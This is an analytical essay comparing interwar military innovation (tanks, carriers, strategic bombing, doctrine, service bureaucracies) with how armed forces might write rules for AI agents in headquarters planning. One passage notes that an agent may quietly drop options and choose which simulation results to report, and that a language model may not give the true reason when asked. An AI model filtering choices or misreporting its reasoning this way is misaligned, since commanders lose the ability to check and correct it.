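# What military innovation between the world wars suggests about AI agents in command

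## The interwar problem and the AI problem

In the interwar period (1919–1939), the major armed forces had to decide how to use a set of new machines. Tanks, bombers and the first aircraft carriers had appeared by the end of the First World War, and radio sets were becoming small enough to fit in a vehicle. Radar followed in the 1930s. Several countries had access to most of these technologies at roughly the same time but used them very differently. Britain built the first tanks, but the German army used tanks to break the French front in May 1940.

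Scholars treat this as a problem of military innovation, meaning a large change in how a force fights, which usually needs new organisation and training as well as new equipment. The interwar period is useful for studying such change because rival forces worked on the same kinds of machines in the same two decades and then fought each other in the Second World War.

Armed forces now face a similar choice about AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps, with limited human input between them. In a headquarters, agents could read reports, draft plans and write orders, as officers do today. Someone has to write rules on who checks an agent's work, how far a commander should rely on it, and what the agent may decide.

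### Doctrine, staffs and the chain of command

Doctrine is the official, taught account of how a force intends to fight. The *Army doctrine primer (ADP)*, a since-withdrawn British publication from the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, defines it as a set of beliefs or principles that people hold and teach. The U.S. Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019) adds that doctrine is "authoritative but requires judgment in application". It separates doctrine, which covers how the army operates now, from concepts, which are proposals for fighting differently, usually 5 to 15 years ahead.

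Doctrine reduces how much commanders have to explain. If every officer has learned that a change in the main effort also moves the priority for artillery and supplies, a commander can announce the change in one sentence. Doctrine also reflects a view of what war is like. According to the U.S. Army, armies that regard war as predictable tend to write doctrine that controls events more tightly than armies that regard it as chaotic. Interwar France and Germany were near opposite ends of that range. The French taught the methodical battle, in which operations proceeded step by step and were centrally timed. The Germans favoured what armies now call mission command, in which the superior states the aim and subordinates choose the means.

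A chain of command runs from the top of a force down to its smallest unit, and each commander in it gives orders to the level below and answers to the level above. A commander's staff officers gather information, draw up options and write orders. According to Boise State University's *Staff Positions* (2014), a chief of staff directs the staff's work, and coordinating officers each take one or more broad fields, such as intelligence or supply. Staff officers do not normally command the fighting units. They have influence because they shape what the commander sees, and their mistakes go out under the commander's name.

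### What the forces did with the new machines

*Two Lectures*, by the military historian Murray (2002), compares most of the forces below, and most of the verdicts are his. Events after 1939 appear only as evidence of how interwar choices turned out. That evidence runs into 1943 for American tanks and bombers because they first met German forces in the second half of 1942.

| Technology | Country | What the force did with it | How it turned out |
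|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | Britain | Ran trials with mechanised units, but sidelined leading tank advocates and undervalued officers' professional study | Poor results in France in 1940 and long stretches of trouble in the North African desert |
| Tanks | France | Fitted tanks into the methodical battle; the high command dictated what its schools taught | Defeat in six weeks in 1940 |
| Tanks | Germany | Combined tanks with infantry, artillery and aircraft, building on close study of 1918 | Breakthrough on the Meuse in 1940; supply and intelligence too weak for a world war |
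| Tanks | United States | Kept a small army in scattered garrisons, with no large manoeuvres until war had begun in Europe | Learned to combine its arms in battle, at heavy cost |
| Carriers | United States | Wargamed carrier battles before it had a working carrier, then learned to launch many aircraft quickly | Turned the Japanese advance in 1942 despite the loss of its battle fleet |
| Carriers | Britain | Operated carriers early, with small numbers of aircraft on each | Small strikes, some very effective, as at Taranto in 1940 |
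| Carriers | Japan | Built a strong carrier arm and, by 1941, massed six large carriers in one force | Surprise at Pearl Harbor in 1941; four carriers lost at Midway in 1942 |
| Bombers | Britain | Concentrated on long-range bombing, with no specific enemy in mind | Little ability to scout for or support ground troops early in the war |
| Bombers | United States | Planned high-altitude precision raids on key industries and expected no serious air defence | Disastrous losses over Schweinfurt in 1943 |
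| Radar-based air defence | Britain | Joined radar, fighters and control rooms in a single system | Held off the German air force in 1940 |

No country in the table succeeded or failed at everything. Britain did well with radar but badly with tanks. The American navy produced perhaps the most inventive carrier force in the world, while the American army held hardly any exercises. Wealth and engineering talent therefore cannot fully explain the results, and neither can military spending. The US navy did much of its best thinking in the 1920s on thin budgets, and German officers practised with cars covered in plywood to stand in for tanks. In 1940 the panzer (armoured) divisions made up less than a tenth of the German army.

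Two cautions apply to the table. First, Murray points out that historians work backwards from a famous result and so leave out the doubts that people had at the time. For example, after one experiment with tanks, the future field marshal Gerd von Rundstedt told Heinz Guderian, the main German advocate of armour, that it was all nonsense. Second, "innovation" sounds like praise, but Kuo (2021) uses British armour between the wars to test a theory of harmful innovation, in which a force changes a great deal and fights worse as a result. Murray reads the same case mainly as an army that did not take its profession seriously enough. These cannot both be the whole explanation, so anyone drawing a lesson about AI from British tanks has to decide whether the army changed too little or changed in a way that hurt it.

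### How a staff makes a plan

The rules that forces write for AI agents will mostly concern work inside a headquarters, so the order of that work matters. American staffs follow the US Army's military decision-making process. *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older Army manual, lists seven steps: receipt of mission; mission analysis; the development, analysis, comparison and approval of courses of action (the Army's term for options); and the production of orders. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015) follows the same sequence.

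Suppose a brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, gets an order to capture a bridge intact within 48 hours so that a division can cross the river.

When the staff receives a mission, it collects the division's order, maps and intelligence, works out how many hours it has, and assesses how tired its own members are. The commander gives initial guidance, and a short warning order goes to the battalions so they can start moving before a plan exists.

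To analyse a mission, officers separate the tasks that the order names (take the bridge) from those it only implies (clear the hill above the bridge, remove any explosives). They study the enemy, the ground, the weather and the civilians nearby, and write down which of their beliefs are facts and which are assumptions. The commander does a separate analysis at the same time and uses it to judge the staff's. The staff also sets the criteria for choosing between options before it has any options to favour.

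The staff develops options, such as a direct attack or a crossing upstream followed by an attack from behind. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, notes that a human staff can usually weigh only two or three.

To compare the options, the staff first plays each one through against the enemy's likely reactions, then scores them on criteria it has already chosen. The Marine Corps also wargames its options this way, and the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* makes the wargame a separate step.

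**Decide.** The commander picks one, alters it, or sends the staff back to start again.

**Issue orders.** The staff writes the full order, and each battalion begins its own, smaller version of the same process.

This process is thorough on paper, but units under pressure skip steps, and the Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that errors from the early steps cause more trouble as planning goes on. Scott (2024), in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)*, adds that many battalion planners are young and inexperienced, and that the senior officers who should teach them have often had little practice either. Planning software appeals to armies in good part because they are short of time and practised planners.

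### Decision aids and agents

Militaries have used decision support systems since the 1970s, at first with decision trees that specialists wrote by hand and more recently with models that learn from data (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). These systems can generate, evaluate and rank options. An AI decision aid is software that ranks, predicts or recommends while a person decides.

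COA-GPT, an experimental system at the US Army's research laboratory, uses a language model to draft courses of action. Officers give it the mission in text and images. It returns options in seconds, dozens if they want, and revises them when the officers object. After they approve one, a simulation scores it, adding ten points for destroying an enemy unit or seizing key ground and subtracting ten for losing a friendly unit or having it retreat. Gallitelli, an Italian army major, likes the speed but criticizes the score because it depends on knowing exactly where every unit is, which commanders don't know in war. Still, a person reviews the output at each step and can reject it.

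An agent could run on the same language model as an aid, but more would happen between human checks. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025), an article by a US Army reserve officer who studies strategy, predicts that agents will parse manuals, draft plans and fuse intelligence, and so shrink headquarters that have grown too large to hide from missiles and drones. The author led a research team that tested several staff designs on three scenarios of a war over Taiwan, and the best performer in each scenario kept people in a continuous feedback loop with the agents. That result is encouraging, but it is a designer's report on simulated problems. The following example shows how an aid and an agent might differ at the bridge.

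| Planning step | A decision aid could | An agent could |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the mission | Summarise the division's order | Build the timetable, fetch the maps and send the battalions a warning order |
| Analyse it | Mark likely enemy positions on drone images | Notice that the report on the river's depth is old and send a drone to look again |
| Develop options | Draft a dozen plans on request | Draft them, discard the ones that fail its own checks and refine the rest |
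| Compare them | Score each plan on the staff's criteria | Run hundreds of simulated battles, vary the assumptions and select which results to report |
| Decide | Show a ranking to the commander | Switch to the upstream crossing if the enemy destroys the bridge, within limits that the commander set beforehand |
| Issue orders | Draft an order for an officer to edit | Send each battalion its order, follow the reports and amend the order as they come in |

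Most of the worry is about the row marked "decide", but an agent may settle much of the decision before that step. If it has already dropped the upstream crossing as impractical, the commander chooses only among plans that leave it out. Human staffs have always had this power, but a commander can ask a staff officer in person why an option disappeared, whereas a language model asked the same question may not give the true reason.

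Some products do not fall clearly on one side. The Maven Smart System, which American forces use to fuse sensor data and find targets, can gain new functions through a software update. Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one type of military AI often does not apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. With agents, one also has to name the planning step.

### Delegation, trust and oversight

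People often run three questions together when they ask whether a machine is "under human control".

Delegation is the authority a commander gives a subordinate or a system to decide within stated limits. A written rule can specify whether an agent may send a drone or a warning order.

Trust concerns what people do with the output. Calibrated trust means relying on a source to a degree that matches how often it is right. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output despite other evidence that should have led one to reject it, and algorithm aversion is rejecting output that is better than one's own judgment. Gallitelli expects opaque systems to produce both errors, since officers who cannot see the reasoning have little to go on except habit and mood. A rule alone cannot ensure calibrated trust, because trust depends on how people behave when they are tired at night.

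Oversight means that people can check, stop, reconstruct and answer for what a system or subordinate does. With oversight at the bridge, an officer can see why the agent dropped an option and can halt an order before the battalions move. A month later, an investigator can reconstruct the sequence of events, and a named person answers for the result.

A force can answer these questions inconsistently without noticing. Imagine that a brigade forbids its agent to send anything without an officer's approval. By the second night the duty officer has watched it get forty messages right, and she approves the next one unread. The brigade has formally delegated nothing, but she now relies on the agent completely, and her approval no longer provides any oversight. A neighbouring brigade might let its agent direct drones freely while the intelligence officers, who dislike the agent, ignore the pictures.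 That brigade has delegated a lot to an agent its officers barely trust, so the drone flights are wasted.

The same mismatches occur between people, including in the interwar armies. German commanders gave subordinates wide freedom and then examined the results severely, even after the quick victory over Poland in 1939. In France, General Maurice Gamelin, the army's chief, held authority tightly and required officers to get the high command's approval before they published on military subjects. One officer recalled that silence followed until 1940. Gamelin had a great deal of control, but his order left him fewer ways to find out that the doctrine was wrong.

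Scholars have mostly attributed the interwar differences to bureaucracy, civil-military relations, or wargames and exercises. Each explanation is based on tanks, aircraft and ships, but should also suggest who will write the rules for AI agents and what those people will want to protect. Which of them, if any, predicts the rules that armed forces will set on delegation, trust and oversight?

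## Doctrinal lag: what it is and whether it happened

Doctrinal lag is the usual name for the time between a technology becoming usable in the field and the arrival of doctrine that explains how to use it well. For tanks, the lag was shorter than the common story suggests, and for bombers the doctrine came first. Bureaucracy, civil-military relations and wargames are rival explanations of why armed forces were supposedly slow to work out what their new machines were for.

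### Four delays

A force goes through several stages before it fights well with a new weapon. Engineers turn the invention into equipment that troops can use, and someone writes doctrine for it. The force then creates units with the right mix of people and machines, and those units practise until the doctrine becomes habit. An army can be quick at one stage and slow at the next. British and German progress with tanks compares roughly as follows.

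| Delay | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Invention to fielding | About a year and a half: work began in early 1915 and tanks went into action in September 1916 | A handful of tanks in 1918, then a treaty ban; new tanks reached the army in numbers from 1934 |
| Fielding to doctrine | About two years to a working method (1918); 13 years to a separate doctrine for armoured brigades (1929) | None: manuals on combining infantry, artillery and tanks came out from 1921, before the new tanks did |
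| Doctrine to organisation | Four years to a permanent tank brigade (1933), eight to a mobile division (1937) | Two years from the main field manual (1933) to the first three panzer divisions (1935) |
| Organisation to trained habit | About five years: tanks, infantry and guns worked together routinely only from late 1942 | About four years: Poland exposed faults in 1939, and the army retrained over the winter |

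Britain led on these dates until the early 1930s. By 1918 its army had an effective method of attack. It shelled the German guns heavily, then sent infantry and tanks forward together behind a moving curtain of shells. This method became standard doctrine after 1919. German officers had hardly any tanks, so they wrote about how the different arms should cooperate, and some trained secretly at a tank school in the Soviet Union. When the German army got tanks, it already had a doctrine they could fit into. The two armies differed mainly in how long they took to organise their forces around their doctrine.

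The table also shows that the word "well" makes the definition ambiguous. Britain had a doctrine for armoured brigades in 1929. If that doctrine was good, the lag ended then and the trouble came later; if it was bad, the lag lasted until 1942, and the army spent those 13 years moving further from the doctrine it had started with. Searle (2023), in *The Great Doctrine Disaster*, takes the more generous view that British armoured doctrine was coherent and inventive until 1935, when the army suppressed its new *Tank Training* manual and chose to mechanise the cavalry instead of expanding the Royal Tank Corps. It also stopped coordinating its manuals and issued scattered training pamphlets instead.

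Forces can also lose skills they once had. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of *Victory to Defeat*, a history of the British army from 1918 to 1940, cooperation between British aircraft and ground troops did not return to its 1918 standard until 1942–43. The methods already existed, but the army had shrunk from 3.5 million men to 350,000 within two years of the armistice, and most of the people who had practised them had left.

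### Doctrine ahead of the machine

Strategic bombing is hard to reconcile with the view that military doctrine always lags behind technology. The Royal Air Force became an independent service in 1918, and between the wars its leaders taught that long-range bombers could decide a war by wrecking an enemy's industry and morale. The politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". This doctrine assumed that crews could find a distant target, at night if necessary, and hit it. The RAF did little to test that assumption, and for the first two years of the war it judged its accuracy largely from its crews' own reports.

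In August 1941 D. M. Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, checked those reports against more than 600 photographs that bombers had taken on night raids in June and July. He counted an aircraft as successful if it came within five miles of its target, a circle of more than 75 square miles. Among crews who reported attacking the target, about one in three came that close. The figure was two in three over the French ports, but one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen under a new moon. About a third of the aircraft sent out never reported an attack, so only about one in five of the whole force came within five miles.

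Bomber Command's leaders disputed the Butt Report's figures, but within six months the RAF had switched to targets its crews had some chance of finding. A directive of February 1942 ordered them to bomb the built-up areas of cities. Radio navigation aids improved accuracy from 1942 onwards, so part of the prewar doctrine became feasible years after the RAF had adopted it.

The US Air Corps Tactical School, by contrast, taught that bombers flying in tight formation by day could defend themselves and destroy particular factories. On 14 October 1943 German defences shot down 60 of the 291 bombers sent to Schweinfurt. The Americans resumed deep raids in early 1944 with long-range fighter escorts. Even so, the US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated after the war that only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets had landed within 1,000 feet of the aiming point.

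Neither air force was slow to write doctrine. Both wrote it for a capability they hoped to have, then assumed they had it.

### Doctrine that made an army worse

British armour may be a case of something worse than lateness: innovation that destroys more capability than it creates. Kuo argues in his 2021 draft and in *Dangerous Changes* (*International Security*, 2022) that innovation builds up one capability partly by weakening others, so it can leave a force weaker overall. He thinks this is most likely when a service's commitments grow while its money and manpower shrink, which he calls a "wicked mismatch". Officers then need to do far more with far less, so they consider radical proposals they would normally reject, read weak evidence generously, and adopt the new method before its critics have had a fair chance to challenge it. A service under only one of those pressures can test the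 new method while keeping its old skills.

The interwar British army fits the first half of this well. It had to garrison an empire that covered a quarter of the globe, carry out duties in Ireland and meet a treaty obligation in western Europe. In August 1919 the cabinet told the services to plan on no great war for ten years, and from 1928 until 1932 it renewed that assumption daily. The army's net budget estimates fell by a quarter between 1922–23 and 1925–26. Tank advocates proposed mechanisation as a solution. J. F. C. Fuller, the best-known advocate, reckoned that one mechanised division would be worth four or more ordinary ones in a great war, and almost any number in a small one.

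Kuo's evidence for the second half is how the army handled bad news. A mechanised force missed its objectives in the exercises of 1927 and 1928, yet the army's chief, Sir George Milne, was sure it was on the right lines. In 1934 an infantry division trapped a mobile force with mines and anti-tank guns. Tank officers blamed the commander, George Lindsay, who had wanted a division with a better mix of arms, and the idea of an independent tank brigade gained support. The critic Victor Germains warned in print about anti-tank weapons and breakdowns, but the *Army Quarterly* dismissed his points as theoretical. The armoured division gradually lost infantry and guns, until the last prewar version had one infantry battalion, compared with the four that became standard during the war.

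Kuo measures the result in North Africa from February 1941 to November 1942, because the British ought to have won there. They began almost every battle with more tanks, infantry and artillery, and their equipment was about as good as the enemy's, apart from the anti-tank guns. Open desert suited fast all-tank formations, and Percy Hobart, the leading believer in them, had trained the troops there. The British still performed poorly until they went back to fighting with all arms together. Kuo treats that return to older methods as a sign of harmful innovation, because an army does not normally abandon a change that has worked.

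The evidence about process is strong, since the criticisms were reasonable and officers made them at the time. The claim about cause is weaker. Kuo himself says that the German comparison illustrates his theory without testing it, so the claim rests on one army. His choice of dates also leaves out the winter of 1940–41, when a small British force routed a large Italian army. He gives reasons for this, namely that the armoured division fought only minor skirmishes and the Italians had poor tanks and low morale, but the omission also suits his argument. His dissertation, *Military Magic*, adds American cases, including air force and navy bombing plans before Korea and the army's "pentomic" division of the 1950s.

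Kuo and Searle disagree mainly about whether the armour pamphlets of 1929 and 1931 were sound. The 1931 edition allowed for artillery support against prepared positions but treated such attacks as rare, when in the desert they were common. This supports Kuo's view of the doctrine's content, though Searle may still be right that the muddle after 1935 made the doctrine harder to correct.

Doctrine can therefore fail by being late, early or wrong, and early and wrong look much alike in peacetime. They can sometimes be told apart, though only in hindsight, by whether the doctrine works once the equipment improves. Better navigation and fighter escorts made much of the bombing doctrine workable, but better tanks did not fix the all-tank brigade, which needed infantry and guns. Tuck (2023), a strategist at King's College London, draws the lesson from Kuo's case that the more radical a change is,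 the fewer choices a force has left if it has guessed wrong.

### AI reaches its users first

Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, argues that AI has broken the old pattern of slow adoption. Laser-guided bombs worked in Vietnam years before they became central to how American forces fought. AI tools now go from laboratory to combat in months, and doctrine, training and oversight lag behind. Kreps describes four ways this happens.

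Some tools arrive from the top, with senior sponsors and money. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme to pick out objects in drone video, went from training its algorithms to live use in under a year. Others come in through exercises. At Talisman Sabre, a large exercise in 2025, allied forces tried software that fuses sensor data. Kreps warns that a tidy exercise can make such tools look readier than they are. Units also pick up commercial or open-source tools without going through official channels, which she calls "shadow" adoption, much as American soldiers took to civilian GPS receivers in the 1990s. The last route is constant updating in a war zone. Developers of Delta, Ukraine's battlefield awareness system, pushed changes to it while units were using it in combat, sometimes within days.

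She worries that each unit ends up using the machine in its own way. NATO officials described member states that apply different confidence thresholds to similar systems, so two allies could look at the same data and only one would fire. She wants common thresholds, a record attached to every AI recommendation, and exercises that give several units identical inputs to see where their responses differ.

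Kreps admits that public evidence on battlefield AI is thin, and not all of her examples support her point. A soldier who pairs a scouting drone with an attack drone has improvised a tactic, as soldiers have always done, and doesn't need AI to do it. Her claim about the order of events is easier to check for office software, because the Pentagon publishes numbers on it.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In June, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the number of AI users had risen from 80,000 that December to 1.5 million. By the start of September, when the department announced that ChatGPT and Grok would join the platform, Fortune (2026) put the number at 1.7 million out of a workforce of about 3 million. Later that month, Harper (2026) reported about half a million "power users", and Graham (2026) reported more than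 2 million users in one week, the highest total so far. Officials do not always make clear whether they are counting daily, weekly or total users, so the exact rate of growth is uncertain, but use has clearly increased.

Agents spread quickly too. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) announced on 10 March that military and civilian staff could build their own agents on the platform for unclassified work. Kelly is a Google executive and was selling a product, but about six weeks later a defence official told DefenseScoop (2026) that staff had made 100,000 agents. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said of the period before the launch that "the rules were unclear, so we just blew through that." He was talking about which tools people could use and for what, not about doctrine for battle, but his remark fairly describes the order of events.

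The Air Force already had some AI doctrine when GenAI.mil opened. It had published Doctrine Note 25-1, *Artificial Intelligence*, eight months earlier, in April 2025. The service's announcement, JBSA News' *Air Force releases new doctrine note on artificial intelligence* (2025), describes the note as a bridge between existing policy and new operational needs. It lists human-machine teaming, ethical use, data bias and cybersecurity, and mentions an appendix to help airmen judge whether an AI tool suits their mission. Its examples are drone aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters and software that predicts when parts will fail. The announcement does not mention agents, so it does not cover whether one may send a message on an airman's behalf. Within a year, airmen could build agents at their desks.

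So Kreps's claim needs narrowing. The Air Force had doctrine for AI before mass use, but that doctrine concentrated on kinds of AI other than the one people took up. The wider complaint about slowness persists in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, which criticises the "slow and incomplete application" of battlefield lessons to American training and doctrine.

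Measured by the four delays, AI agents have a very short wait between invention and fielding, and people are forming trained habits with them before either doctrine or organisation is in place. Anyone with a GenAI.mil account can have settled habits by the end of the month. This could not happen with tanks, because a lieutenant in 1925 could not form habits with a tank his army had not bought.

The bombing case is a closer warning than the tank case in one respect, because the Pentagon can count its AI users much as Bomber Command counted the crews who said they had attacked. Neither count measures accuracy. Fortune (2026) reported in June that fewer than half of the department's employees were using AI, and that nobody had yet shown whether the work was any good. An equivalent of the Butt Report for staff work would compare a sample of AI-assisted plans and summaries with what turned out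 to be true.

The danger Kuo describes looks less immediate, at least for the United States as a whole. American commitments are growing, but money is not shrinking. The Senate committee calls its 2027 recommendation the largest annual discretionary defence budget in the country's history in real terms. The danger looks closer inside headquarters, because armies want smaller staffs and already lack practised planners. A force that cuts planners because agents can draft orders, before anyone has measured how good those orders are, will have made much the same bet as an army that gave an armoured division only one infantry battalion.

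### Rules that come after habits

This suggests that when an armed force writes its rules after people have formed habits with a technology, the rules will tend to make those habits official. The people who draft doctrine ask units what they do and write down a tidier version. Banning a common practice means retraining everyone who relies on it, and it embarrasses whoever encouraged them. At the Pentagon, that encouragement has included an Uncle Sam-style poster reading "I want YOU to use AI".

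The interwar cases give some support. After 1918 the British and German armies both wrote their wartime methods into their manuals, and in 1942 the RAF changed its aim to fit what its crews could already do. Writing existing habits into doctrine isn't necessarily a mistake. The methods of 1918 had been tested in combat, and the Germans did well by building on theirs. Habits formed by using AI agents for unclassified office work have had no such test, and an owner who sees an agent make a small error in a travel budget learns very little about how it would handle a river crossing.

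For agents in headquarters, the prediction is that the first detailed rules will allow the summaries, draft orders and officer-built agents that staffs already use. They will probably require an approval that officers already give by habit, whether or not they read what they approve. The firm prohibitions will mostly cover things that hardly anyone does yet. Ideas from private use will also enter the rules. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) proposes that the Pentagon organise agents under commanders and qualify them on real missions. Nichols has run dozens of agents as a hobby in a Maryland basement since 2023, using the principles of mission command he learned in the military. The proposal may well be a good one, but he developed his habits with agents that search for cheap computer hardware.

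Two cases count against the prediction. Kreps recounts that Ukrainian soldiers came to depend on messaging apps, yet in September 2024 the government banned Telegram from state-issued devices because Russia could exploit it. The British armour pamphlets of 1929 also broke with the army's wartime habits instead of ratifying them. Both exceptions can be explained, the first by a security threat and the second by the condition of the British army, which had shrunk, was under pressure and had lost most of its veterans. But with so few cases on either side, the prediction is only slightly more likely than not to hold.

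The doctrinal lag explanation would look wrong if a service withdrew an agent function that hundreds of thousands of people used every week, without an accident, leak or defeat forcing it to. It would also be doubtful if two services with similar habits wrote very different rules, since something other than habit would then explain the difference. It does not apply to planning staffs who do not yet have agents on their classified networks. Doctrine writers can still prepare for those agents before they arrive, as the Germans did with tanks.

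## The bureaucratic explanation: who owns the new thing

The officers who write doctrine belong to a service, and usually to a branch within it, such as the infantry or the signals. The branch trains them and has a large say in who gets promoted. When a new machine arrives, the force either gives it to an existing branch or creates a new organisation for it. The bureaucratic explanation is that much of what happened to tanks and aircraft between the wars followed from that choice.

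The American political scientists Barry Posen and Stephen Rosen developed the idea in different directions. Posen asked why large forces resist change, and Rosen asked how some change anyway. Griffin (2017) notes in *Military Innovation Studies*, a survey of the field, that people often call Posen the field's father.

### Why large forces resist change

Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) applied the study of large organisations to interwar France, Britain and Germany.

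1. A large organisation exists to do some task regularly and at scale. Its managers break the task into routines, train people in them, and promote the people who master them.
2. Routines work only while conditions stay predictable, so managers try to reduce uncertainty. They also want autonomy, because outsiders who interfere are a source of uncertainty too.
3. War is about as uncertain as any activity gets, and in peacetime a force can't rehearse it realistically. Officers therefore put a high value on a settled way of fighting that everyone knows, above all for the first days of a war.
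4. A new way of fighting gives up some of that certainty. The force might have to go to war with half-learned routines, and officers who rose by mastering the old ones lose standing.
5. Left to themselves, then, officers will seldom change much. They will attach a new machine to what they already do, and larger changes will mostly follow a defeat or pressure from politicians.

The bureaucratic explanation doesn't require officers to be stupid or lazy. A commander who distrusts an untested method in the month before a war is being sensible. Rosen himself accepted this. The Strategy Bridge's *The New Testament of Strategic Innovation* quotes him as saying that military organisations have difficulty changing because "they are designed not to change".

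### How some of them change anyway

*Winning the Next War* (Rosen 1994, first published 1991) treats peacetime and wartime innovation as separate problems. Rosen also explains peacetime innovation as a series of steps.

1. A service is not a single body with one opinion. Its branches argue about how to win the next war and which of them will matter most in it.
2. Change starts when respected senior officers decide that the world has shifted in a lasting way, and work out a new account of how their service would win. Rosen calls this a new theory of victory.
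3. They turn it into tasks that people can practise, such as finding an enemy fleet from the air and hitting it before it comes within gun range.
4. They then create a route to high rank for the younger officers who practise those tasks, so that a specialist need not drop the specialty to get promoted.
5. Over a decade or two those officers come to run the service, and the change is hard to undo.

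The fourth step matters most. A minister can order a change and a maverick officer can publicise one, but neither sits on the promotion board. If the board keeps promoting people who did the old job, ambitious lieutenants will go back to it.

Posen and Rosen could both be right about much of this, since a service could resist change for Posen's reasons until a few admirals overcame the resistance in the way Rosen describes. They disagree about whether a service can change without a defeat or outside pressure.

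### Aircraft at sea

The US Navy created its Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921 and put Rear Admiral William Moffett in charge. Moffett was a mainstream officer who had recently commanded the battleship *Mississippi*. *Incubate Innovation* and other histories from the Naval History and Heritage Command report that the ship's crew tried flying from a wooden deck over a gun turret.

Moffett's bureau had unusual powers. According to *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011), it wrote the requirements for new aircraft, drew up the navy's aviation budget, and ran a government aircraft factory in Philadelphia. It also trained the navy's pilots and had some control over their promotion. Its officers came from the fleet and returned to it after their tours, so the people who chose an aircraft might have to fly it from a ship a few years later.

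In June 1926 Congress passed a law that reserved command of aircraft carriers and seaplane tenders for naval aviators or qualified air observers, and command of air stations, flying schools and flying units for aviators. These command rules are the part of the story that best fits Rosen's theory. Carrier captains could qualify through the shorter observer's course, as Moffett had in 1922, although the law is often described as requiring them to be pilots. The law also set a target of 1,000 useful aircraft within five years.

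The law gave young pilots something to aim for and older officers a reason to learn to fly. Ernest King, who ran the navy in the Second World War, qualified as a pilot in 1927 at the age of 48. William Halsey qualified in 1935, at 52, so that he could command a carrier. Rosen's process should take a generation, but the navy shortened it by teaching some future admirals to fly. The navy still had more pilots than senior posts for them, though, and most aviators had to do ordinary duty on ships.

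Britain had started well ahead, but in April 1918 the government merged the Royal Navy's air service, with more than 50,000 men, into the new Royal Air Force. For most of the next two decades the RAF owned the aircraft that flew from the navy's ships. From 1924 naval officers could fill up to 70 per cent of the pilots' posts, but they held RAF rank alongside their naval rank, and neither service had much reason to promote a man for being good at carrier flying. The RAF's leaders justified its independence by claiming that bombers could win a war without help from an army or a navy, and carrier squadrons did not support that claim. In 1937 the government decided to return naval aviation to the navy, which took full control in May 1939, a little over three months before the war. The navy then had about 230 front-line aircraft.

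The dependence lasted into 1945. By November 1944 an American training scheme was supplying 44 per cent of the Royal Navy's new pilots. When British carriers attacked oil plants in Sumatra in January 1945, only 12 of the 124 aircraft in one raid were British designs built in Britain. Ownership before 1939 can't explain all of this, because wartime factories had other priorities.

British naval aviators had plenty of ideas, too. Early in the war they worked out how to direct fighters from a ship by radar, and American observers took the method home. Hone and colleagues wrote their study to explain why Britain, after 1945, was the first to develop the steam catapult, the angled flight deck and the optical landing aid, the three devices that let carriers operate jets. Bad ownership between the wars seems to have reduced Britain's supply of aircraft and admirals more than its inventiveness.

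Posen's premise about autonomy helps explain both navies, though in the American case it leads to a result he did not expect. Billy Mitchell, an army general, was campaigning for an independent air force that would have taken the navy's aircraft, much as the RAF had taken the Royal Navy's. An account from the U.S. Naval Institute describes Mitchell and his allies bringing plans, data and propaganda posters to discussions. His campaign gave even admirals who cared nothing for aircraft a reason to keep them. Moffett's bureau became the main obstacle to a single air department, and a 1997 thesis, *The Paradoxical Paradigm*, argues that Mitchell himself prevented the separate air force he wanted. The wish for autonomy usually makes a service cautious, but it can also make it adopt something quickly when a rival is about to take it.

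### Tanks on land

The two armies made opposite choices about tanks, and both got poor results.

In 1920 Congress abolished the US Army's wartime Tank Corps and gave its tanks to the infantry. Within two years army policy was that tanks existed to help riflemen keep advancing. Dwight Eisenhower, then a young tank officer, published an article in 1920 arguing that tanks should do more. He later recalled that the Chief of Infantry told him his ideas were wrong and dangerous, and threatened him with a court martial if he published any more of them. When the cavalry wanted tanks in the 1930s, it had to call them "combat cars", because by law tanks belonged to the infantry. Lack of money was at least as big a problem, since the army built only a few dozen tanks between 1920 and the mid-1930s, but the infantry's ownership also let it decide what those tanks were for.

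The army resolved this in July 1940, after the fall of France, by setting up an Armored Force under its own commander. The chiefs of infantry and cavalry had opposed the idea. Since only Congress could create a new branch, the army called the force a "service test".

Britain kept a separate Tank Corps, which became a permanent part of the army in 1923. Tank officers had their own regiment, their own schools and a route to high rank, and Percy Hobart had become a major general by 1937. On Rosen's theory, this should have gone well. Britain did have the most adventurous tank thinking in the world for a decade, but the resulting doctrine failed in the desert, with too little infantry and too few guns. Officers who had built their careers on tanks had little to gain by asking for more soldiers from other branches. George Lindsay, a tank officer who wanted a better mix of tanks, infantry and guns,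 lost that argument after the 1934 exercise.

Germany's tank force developed out of the inspectorate that ran the army's motor transport. The inspectorate's chief, Oswald Lutz, and his chief of staff, Guderian, turned it into a tank branch in the early 1930s. Tank officers had their own organisation, but they fought in divisions that also had infantry, artillery and engineers, and each division's commander had to make all of them work together.

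### What separates the cases

Naval aviation flourished inside the American navy, but tanks stagnated inside the American infantry. A separate organization did not guarantee success either, since the British Tank Corps produced plenty of change but a bad doctrine. Two other conditions better distinguish the successes from the failures.

| Case | Could a specialist reach high command? | Did specialists have to work closely with the force they would fight beside? | Position by 1940 |
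|---|---|---|---|
| US naval aviation | Yes, with reserved commands from 1926 | Yes, through fleet tours and exercises | Carriers that many admirals understood |
| British naval aviation | Hardly, until the navy regained control | Partly, under two masters | Skilled crews with few and mostly dated aircraft |
| US tanks | Not as a tank specialist | Yes, as the infantry's helpers | No armoured divisions until July |
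| British tanks | Yes, within the Tank Corps | Only loosely | Armoured formations short of infantry and guns |
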